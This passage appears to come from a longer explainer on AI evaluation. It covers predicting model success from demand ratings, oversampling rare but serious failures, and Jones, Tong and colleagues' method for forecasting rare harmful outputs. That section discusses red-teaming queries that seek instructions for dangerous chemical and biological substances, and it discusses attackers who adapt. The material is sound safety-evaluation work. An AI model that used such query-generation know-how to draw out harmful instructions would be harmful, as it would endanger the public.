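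The ratings show that some benchmarks measure something other than what they were designed to measure. A Chinese civil service exam that is supposed to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most other scales. Several tests of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they can hardly separate good models from better ones.

To predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each of 15 models, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared these classifiers with one based on word embeddings and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to one it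 got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks seen in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings outperform fine-tuning on unfamiliar tasks but not on familiar ones. An AUROC of 0.75 means the classifier ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one in three out of four pairs. That is useful for deciding which answers a person should check, but too weak to rely on for any single answer.

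The average also hides a decline for the more advanced models. On new benchmarks, AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions to a shortage of very difficult items and to combinations of demands that their collection barely covers. The second explanation is another instance of the problem of unsampled kinds. All 15 models are now old, and the scales would need harder levels for current ones.

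The predicted chances were close to the actual success rates on average, with a typical error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks. This may help people who can't easily grade real questions. For example, a transit agency could have a language model rate 10,000 rider messages and average the predicted chances, without knowing any of the right answers. It would still need to grade a few hundred to check that the predictions are accurate for its riders' messages.

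Other researchers have also used the ratings. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to select small subsets of benchmarks, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws on them to study propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

The methods described so far estimate an average, which is the wrong target when one failure could be a disaster. If a chatbot gives no dangerous replies to 1,000 randomly drawn test messages, its true rate of dangerous replies could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would give 3,000 dangerous replies over a million messages.

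If the agency knows where serious failures are likely, it can sample those messages more heavily. Suppose 1% of messages come from wheelchair users asking about step-free routes, where a wrong answer can leave someone stranded. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain about ten of these. The agency can draw 500 of them instead, and give them a combined weight of 1% when it reports overall accuracy. It can therefore look for serious failures and still estimate typical performance, as long as it records how it sampled.

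Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the harder case in which a test turns up no failures at all. A language model can give many different replies to one query, so even a query that looks safe has some probability $p$ of producing the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that both failed to produce it in a single try may have probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion. The forecast uses this hidden difference:

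1. Estimate $p$ for each query in the test, from repeated replies or from the model's token probabilities.
2. Convert each $p$ to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating $\psi$ to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to the share $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of queries expected in real use, and convert the score back to a probability.

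The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is approximately straight.

The extrapolation has a simple form, in which $-\ln p$ for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose it is 10 for the worst query in 100 and 5 for the worst in 1,000. Then:

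| Queries | $-\ln p$ for the worst one | Its chance of producing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.25 | 29% |

A test with 1,000 queries and one reply to each would probably have found nothing, although the forecast for 100,000 is alarming.

Many small risks can also add up without any single bad query. The chance of at least one failure when each of $n$ queries gets one reply is

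$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

With 10,000 queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance, this comes to about 9.5%.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries per substance and used small samples to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They report 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

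A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the average error was even larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. For most of these tests, the researchers also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but is only a proxy for useful instructions.

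The forecast assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution, which is almost the textbook IID assumption. Jones and colleagues say so, and limit their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt to the model's replies. Real attackers do adapt, and a new trick that spreads online could make the worst query far more effective than any extrapolation from last month's sample would predict. The method is best suited to predicting what happens when the same kind of use grows a hundredfold, for instance when a company moves from a small trial to a full release.
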